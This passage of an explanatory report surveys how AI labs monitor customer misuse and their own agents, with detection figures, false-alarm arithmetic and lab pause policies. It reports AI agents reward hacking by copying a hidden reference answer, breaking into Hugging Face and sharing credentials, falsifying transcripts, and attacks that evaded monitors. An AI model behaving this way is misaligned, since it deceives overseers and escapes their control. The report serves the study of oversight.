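| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
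| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final version) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in added computation. Anthropic estimates that the final version would increase the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4 by only about 1%.

The gain in security is harder to measure. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version, in about 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of work. If that version were as weak as the rebuilt 2025 design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version, while four attacks on the rebuilt 2025 design had obtained answers to all eight questions. That is better evidence, but testers can miss universal jailbreaks. Paid testers in the bounty programme found none in the third system,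 and experts outside the programme then found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The size of the fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment that ended on 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on its decisions. The figure includes every flag, right or wrong, so the true rate of false alarms cannot be much higher.

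### The safety margin

Those results are for weapons of mass destruction. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, and Anthropic made them stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this approach a "safety margin". Anthropic designed the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless because they resemble harmful ones. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier model.

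The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only the probably harmless requests within the margin. Anthropic says this was true of a bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier within about two weeks, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also caused Fable 5 to block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

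After this episode, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on what it adds to existing tools. Without such a scale, a developer and a government can disagree about whether the same bypass is an emergency.

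The margin can shrink as classifiers improve, but a more capable model may need a wider one. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber abilities. It reports fewer false alarms on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch, but more frequent blocks than on Opus 5, a less capable model.

### OpenAI's and Google's monitors

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier only decides whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to compare the answer with a detailed list of threats and block high-risk answers. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising danger, so the first tier should miss less, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as biology homework, to the more expensive second tier. On Astra, OpenAI supplements the topic classifier with classifiers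 that read activations, much like Anthropic's probe.

OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline examples from real traffic and conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch. It found the safety reasoner about as good as the one for GPT-5.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biology safeguards with its own questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio has cautioned that answers to requests it wanted refused vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

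In cybersecurity tests, four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches found new techniques that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The searches had an advantage over real attackers because they had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies.

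Astra also came with a monitor for cases where a customer's agent does something the customer never asked for, such as deleting files or sending private data elsewhere. The monitor, which OpenAI adapted from the system that watches its own agents, reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. It can pause or end the conversation, but the agent doesn't wait for approval, so it can do harm before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI calls the cost of this monitoring "significant" but gives no percentage.

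Google (2026) describes its monitoring in more general terms and gives no rates that could be compared with Anthropic's or SecureBio's. The company combines automated systems with human reviewers, and looks for misuse of its consumer products in logs, user feedback, social media and reports from trusted partners. The outside signals are useful because they can reveal misuse that Google's own filters missed.

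### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. The following numbers are illustrative.

Of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful. A filter has 95% recall, which means that it flags 95% of the harmful ones, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The results are:

- harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
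- harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

At five minutes per flag, reviewing all the flags takes about 840 hours, and more than 99% of that time is spent on innocent people's conversations.

Now a second filter checks only the flagged conversations. It keeps 98% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

- harmful conversations still flagged: 95 × 0.98 ≈ 93
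- harmless conversations still flagged: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100
- share of flags that are right: 93 ÷ (93 + 100) ≈ 48%

Reviewing the remaining 193 conversations takes about 16 hours, so two people could do it in a day. The first filter missed five of the 100 harmful conversations and the second dropped two more, so seven never reach the reviewers.

The 48% depends heavily on how common misuse is. With only 10 harmful conversations in the 10 million, about 9% of the two filters' flags would be correct. With 1,000, about 90% would be. A developer that doesn't know how common misuse is therefore can't work out from laboratory tests how reliable its flags are, and has to check a sample of the flags instead.

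The second filter also has to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose both wrongly flag ordinary questions about toxins, so the second filter keeps 10% of the false flags instead of 1%. The share of remaining flags that are correct then falls to about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

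Anthropic's real system has a much looser first stage than the example. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% in the end, so it cleared about 99% of what the probe had escalated. A loose first stage makes sense because the second stage only checks what the first one escalates. At Anthropic's final rate, the example's 10 million conversations would produce 5,000 flags. Even if these included all 100 harmful conversations, 98% of the flags would be wrong. That may be acceptable for withholding an answer, but a company that banned an account after every flag would mostly ban innocent customers.

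### What investigators have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include espionage, extortion, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse, but they show what a determined user can do before losing access.

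The report gives a duration for two of the cyber cases. In one, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a paying customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In the other, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

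These periods may differ from the time Anthropic took to notice, because investigators sometimes watch an operation before they end it and a stolen key can stop working for other reasons. Still, three weeks is long compared with the time the attackers needed. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they went from a single stolen token to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal group attacked around 30 AI companies in four days. A ban after several weeks can prevent the next attack, but it doesn't help victims whose data has already been stolen.

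Other cases were larger. A Russian-speaking espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used Claude at every stage from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. It had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment, and Claude found more than a dozen possible ones in one month.

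All the cyber operations used Anthropic's less capable models. Only one misuse case of any type involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that was an attempt at distillation. Fable's stricter classifiers may have deterred or stopped attackers. But Fable had been on general sale for only about two months of the period, and attackers could already do a great deal with cheaper models that had looser filters. Some misuse of Fable may also have gone unnoticed.

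Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found attackers using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but analysed only those with enough evidence for a thorough study. The number of bans can rise because misuse is growing or because detection is improving.

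### Data that nobody keeps

A real-time classifier can check a conversation without storing it, but investigating that conversation later requires a record. Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI stores none of their data. OpenAI's agent monitor still runs on their traffic, but the company can't always explain afterwards why a conversation was stopped.

Monitoring also depends on how a customer's software connects to OpenAI. Some software sends each request separately, with nothing to link it to the previous one. The monitor can check these requests one by one and send an alert, but it can't reassemble them into a single task or pause that task automatically. OpenAI doesn't run the agent monitor on an older interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

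Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models is a compromise. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company promises not to train models on the stored data, to log every time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It plans to use the data to look for misuse and to find and correct false alarms. The activist's campaign lasted about a month, so if an equally long one took place on Fable, investigators who started at the end might find the earliest evidence already being deleted.

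Developers can reduce the intrusion by studying patterns instead of reading individual conversations. Software summarises each conversation, removes identifying details, and groups similar summaries. Staff see only the groups, and only those above a minimum size. Anthropic built such a tool, Clio, in 2024. The method works well for detecting misuse repeated across many accounts, such as a fraud run from hundreds of them. But the minimum group size, which protects users' privacy, also hides a single person with an unusual plan.

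### Work spread across accounts and companies

OpenAI assesses cyber risk across a whole campaign because a user can combine individually acceptable steps from different sessions, accounts and products into an attack. Even an account review covers only one account, so investigators have to connect the steps, and they need a reason to start looking.

Stolen keys make misuse even harder to stop, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. Banning the account cuts off the victim of the theft, and the thief moves on to another key. Anthropic describes a criminal market in which resellers keep replacing stolen keys as they stop working. Identity checks at sign-up don't help much, since the real customer has already passed them.

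Other companies hold some of the evidence. For Fable traffic on Bedrock, Anthropic's investigators depend on Amazon to notice and report a pattern that emerges slowly. An app that sells access to a model may know its users much better than the developer does, but OpenAI's API doesn't require the app to attach an identifier to each user's requests. And when someone uses several developers' models for one operation, as the French-speaking activist did, each developer holds only part of the record. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities where appropriate. That helps after one company has found something, but if each company's part of the record looks harmless, they may never share what they have.

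### Counting the cases that monitoring misses

Developers find it much harder to count the harmful conversations they miss than the ones they catch. In the illustrative example, seven harmful conversations remain among almost 10 million that nobody will review. A small random sample of those would probably miss all seven, for the same reason that a small test before release misses rare failures.

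The practical alternative is to send the system harmful requests on purpose and count how many get through. Anthropic's bounty programmes and OpenAI's outside testers do this before release, and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has tested both the original and the revised safeguards on Fable 5. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extremely strong, but that assessment doesn't include the share of harmful requests they missed. Such tests also measure only the filters, so they don't show whether a human reviewer would have noticed a suspicious account or how long that would have taken.

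An outside evaluator could measure those later steps by running test accounts unknown to the developer's staff and recording which ones the staff find and when. The evaluator would need the developer's permission in advance and would have to use requests that are safe to answer. The result would cover only the kinds of misuse the evaluator thought to imitate. SecureBio's 82.9% is similarly limited because it covers one subject and one set of questions, on a system that OpenAI knew SecureBio was testing.

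## Monitoring the AI agents a lab runs itself

The agents a lab runs itself write its code, carry out its experiments and take its tests. An agent may do something nobody at the lab asked for, and the lab can't respond by closing an account, as it can when a customer misuses a model. Labs therefore monitor these agents with a separate system that looks for misbehaviour by the model instead of by a user.

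### Why internal agents need their own monitoring

Internal agents often run without the safeguards that customers get. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company turns off its cyber classifiers when it measures a model's hacking ability. Research models also tend to get short, generic system prompts. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could cut that rate to less than 1% of the baseline.

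A lab's agents may also have access that no customer's agent has. An agent working on the software for training and testing the next model could sabotage the lab's safety research. Some agents are more capable than any model on sale. The model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Training can also teach a model to cheat. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into the environment that held the original, copied it and handed in a perfect answer, which the automatic grader rewarded. Anyone who checked only the answer would not have known that the agent had cheated and was being rewarded for it.

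### What OpenAI's monitors read

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads that text and the record of the agent's actions for signs of misbehaviour. In the library example, the reasoning and the commands would show where the perfect answer came from.

Before July 2026, OpenAI monitored some of its own AI agents, mainly the coding agents its staff used. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company said it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads". After the incident, it extended the monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive acts and attempts to bypass security controls.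 They examine sequences of actions as well as single ones, because a step such as downloading a file may look harmless until the next step.

By October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes first, like those that check customers' conversations. A model then reviews the agent's work, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, before people respond.

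Monitors can also be used on old records. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research prototype. A monitor running at the time could have revealed the increase early enough for OpenAI to correct it.

### From alert to pause

The response to an alert depends on its severity. OpenAI's monitors notify security and research staff of concerning activity, with a target of 30 minutes after it surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, also page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was also building a way to terminate an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

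When OpenAI published its technical report, it was still drawing up a grading scale to define which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond. The possible triggers it named were attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security. The 30-minute notice is a goal and the 30-minute pause is an expectation, so outsiders would need a record of actual response times to know how often either is met.

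In November the company announced a faster way to stop a research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), adds that the monitors can either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. An automatic pause goes further than the termination planned in the technical report, which happens only after a page goes unanswered. According to Axios, OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

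When people make the decision, the targets allow about an hour from when the monitor notices the activity: 30 minutes to notify them, 30 minutes for them to judge the alert, and 35 seconds to stop the job. That is quick for a human organisation, but agents can do a lot in an hour. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents were sharing live credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first looked at Hugging Face's production settings. The monitor therefore has to catch an attack during the preparation, which lasted days in this case.

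*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI case in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff killed the run only after another two and a half hours. Unless they had paused the run earlier, about 90% of the delay came after the review began. Control Room would shorten only the last step of such a case, unless the monitor paused the run automatically.

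OpenAI's older system could be slower still. According to Blockchain News, in March 2026 it reviewed agents' interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, so longer tasks could go unchecked for longer. An agent that worked for ten hours could have misbehaved in the first hour without anyone knowing until after it had finished.

### Why the estimate for July is weaker than a test

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that, on this account, monitoring wasn't running in July, so it did not fail. This is a fair reply to the claim that the incident proves monitoring doesn't work, but it doesn't show that the new system works.

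OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the estimate, having studied the agents' records for weeks. It says hindsight helped it get better at finding these particular behaviours when reviewing past runs. If the same lessons shaped the monitor, its success on the July records is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack.

The estimate also doesn't include a count of false alarms. A monitor that paged the security team fifty times a day would have paged it before the breach too, but the team might have ignored that page. Even when an alert is correct, staff have to decide how to respond. In late June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity from the same type of evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. A day's warning in July would have been ample, but only if the staff had judged the alert differently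 from the one in June. The new expectation of a pause should make that more likely.

A proper test would fix the monitor's settings first, then hide new simulated attacks in ordinary traffic and record which ones led to a pause, how long that took and how many harmless runs staff also paused. The most informative attacks would be ones the monitor's builders had never seen. OpenAI does use simulated attacks alongside recorded incidents, and it audits its current traffic.

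### Anthropic's detection figures

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, includes figures from simulated attacks. According to Axios, the company ran ten monitoring trials with 40 specially designed attacks. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks, and only eight were caught in every trial.

Axios also gives Anthropic's summary, that the monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. That figure fits the number of attacks caught at least once in ten tries. The chance of catching an attack on a single try must be lower. Besides the 20 attacks that always got through and the eight that never did, there were 12 that the monitoring caught between one and nine times. Across all 400 tries, the number of catches was therefore:

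- at least 8 × 10 + 12 × 1 = 92, or 23%
- at most 8 × 10 + 12 × 9 = 188, or 47%

If the monitor checks an agent's work only once, this range is a better guide than 50%. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 attacks it sometimes caught, but probably not with the 20 it never caught. Those need a different kind of check, or limits on what the agent can do.

The monitor may catch a careless agent more often than it caught these attacks, which Anthropic designed for the test. An agent that misbehaves often also gives the monitor more chances. If each act had an independent 30% chance of detection, five acts would have an 83% chance of producing at least one alert (1 − 0.7⁵). But the chances would not be independent if the agent kept using a method that the monitor can't recognise, and half of Anthropic's attacks seem to have used such methods. Anthropic has also released several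 stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the figures are for an older monitoring system and an older model.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had one of its researchers spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with substantial access to both (METR, 2026). The researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 report. Those claims already included the modest detection rates, so the review is better evidence that Anthropic described its monitoring honestly than that the monitoring is strong. The exercise also produced records of agents carrying out covert attacks, which could help test a monitor on attacks that its builders did not write.

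Outsiders have much less information about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Axios' survey of emergency brakes gives OpenAI's response times and Anthropic's detection rates, but nothing comparable for the other three. They need monitoring just as much. Meta has also reported an escape, and Rein links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

### Coverage

A monitor can catch an agent only if it receives the agent's work. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI's March monitoring system covered more than 99.9% of traffic and had flagged every interaction that employees independently reported. Matching employee reports is a low bar, because employees report only what they notice. The coverage figure was also limited reassurance, because OpenAI's monitoring then focused on coding agents, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a research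 evaluation. The most dangerous work can be in the small share that isn't monitored, or in a category that the figure doesn't count.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review by METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research. The review found weaknesses and gaps in coverage in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*). OpenAI now says it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

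That statement doesn't cover weaker models, and one of the two models in the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol, was weaker than Astra. OpenAI's broader goal of monitoring every workload with tools would cover weaker models too. The extra computing required is one reason a lab might not monitor every workload. Forlini reports that OpenAI's new controls, which include more than monitoring, add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some of its training.

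### False alarms

As with customers' conversations, many alerts will be false because misbehaviour is rare. Inside a lab, it can also be hard to tell whether an alert was false. OpenAI wants its agents to find hidden efficiencies, and it admits that clever shortcuts are difficult to distinguish from cheating during training. Searching the web for an answer may be good research in one task and cheating in another, so a monitor needs information about what the task allowed.

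Because staff must pause an experiment when in doubt, false alarms can interrupt harmless work. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 agent tasks a day, and the monitor wrongly pages staff about one in every 10,000. The staff get ten false pages a day. If they can clear only eight within half an hour, they have to pause two harmless experiments a day, and some may be training runs that occupy thousands of chips. The lab could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more real cases.

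People who have cleared hundreds of false alarms come to expect the next one to be false, and researchers whose experiments keep stopping will press for exceptions. A lab could guard against this by adding simulated incidents to the alerts and checking whether staff still pause the agents involved.

### When written reasoning is unreliable

Chain-of-thought monitoring works best when a model writes down what it is really doing, and so far models often do. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders. Rein finds that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs.

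The records that monitors rely on may not be secure enough. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. But METR's separate investigation of the incident, quoted by Henry, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes were small, and METR could not rule out having missed more convincing ones. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. Either way, labs should follow Rein's advice to treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and to protect the tools that record and display them as carefully as their most important security systems.

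A model's reasoning can also be misleading without any tampering. Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that a chain of thought doesn't always reflect a model's motives. Training can make this worse if a lab punishes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may learn to stop mentioning it and carry on cheating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company designs its training to minimise this risk. Labs can easily grade the chain of thought by accident, though, and OpenAI staff have investigated the effects of doing so during reinforcement learning.

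Activation probes offer a check that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. OpenAI uses probes as its first layer of monitoring, so it no longer relies on written reasoning alone. But a probe detects only the patterns its builders trained it to find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, quoted by Henry, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those of agents that work through long chains of thought.

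The July incident could have been a good test of such methods. But according to Henry, METR's 91-page report never mentions activations, and METR could not run the research prototype to examine it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could no longer run the model either.

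## Who can order a stop, and on what grounds

OpenAI's on-call staff can pause a single experiment when a monitor pages them. Halting a whole model's training or holding back its release costs much more, and senior managers make that decision. Safety frameworks are supposed to settle in advance when managers should do either. But the companies write and interpret these frameworks themselves, and can revise them.

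### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make known kinds of severe harm much more likely, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A Critical model could create an unprecedented threat, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

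Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits "of all severity levels" for them, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That standard did not exist when OpenAI published the framework, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. Since OpenAI writes the standard, it also controls when a halt ends.

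### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic no longer has a general rule to stop at a threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in December. For each capability threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry.

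Anthropic commits to a delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase.

In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

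Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under the policy, Anthropic "would strongly consider" a pause in such a race but does not promise one.

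### Advisers, deciders and overseers

At both companies, executives make the final decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who oversees | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |
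| What changes if a competitor is less careful | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | Anthropic may continue, but the board and the trust must approve |

OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more tests, or find that safeguards are inadequate and recommend changes. It cannot order a stop by itself, because the leadership can reject its advice. Test scores don't determine whether to stop either, because the framework allows "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

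OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally tell the board and the trust about a decision after they have made it. But they need approval from both bodies if they justify going ahead largely by arguing that competitors already create similar risks. This check is useful because the policy gives Anthropic the most freedom to continue when the race is close. The trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers can publish their criticism but have no veto.

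### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine companies had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for releases, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither.

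These numbers count the companies that had a rule but don't measure how strict the rules were. Meta's rule was among the plainest. The company would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without protective measures could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. xAI preferred numerical thresholds, but described them as measures it "may utilize".

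It is harder to find out who would apply these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, collects grades from seven outside reviewers. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and wanted the company to appoint an executive risk officer. At xAI they found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. At OpenAI the lines of authority are clear, but the reviewers wanted to end the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

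Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades reflect those views, but anyone can check the findings about decision rights against the companies' documents.

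### How the pause pledges loosened

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company publishes its old policies and a log of changes.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. There was still some leeway, because under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable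 level.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general commitment with version 3.0. The company argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

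The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse them. The timing also gives some reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below that threshold, but the judgement was more subjective than it liked. After the rewrite, crossing a threshold without the matching safeguards no longer obliged Anthropic to stop.

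Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company and weaker against a pause of a few weeks, which would only slightly reduce a leading developer's ability to do research. The new conditions are also hard to apply, because they depend on what competitors have built and how well they protect it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met.

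If every company reasons this way, each waits for the others to stop first. The institute found this pattern in the companies' statements in favour of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if many well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that all could verify.

In July Anthropic again adjusted its definition of "highly capable", on which both of its commitments to delay depend. It would not treat the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. ABC News reports that in November METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. Although that sounds close to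 the threshold, the policy uses a broader measure of ability and compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic decides whether the speedup METR estimated meets the policy's definition.

### The pause and release of Astra

OpenAI first used its Critical threshold in practice in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It therefore acted without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. It also voluntarily told the White House about the delay in releasing Astra, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of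 Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

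Some training had stopped for a different reason, the break-in at Hugging Face. After it, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. By 18 August, smaller-scale training had resumed under stricter controls, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products continued throughout.

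OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The company had said earlier that it also wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended. It published no score or list of results required to resume the run, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. None of OpenAI's three posts names the person or group that ordered the pause or ended it.

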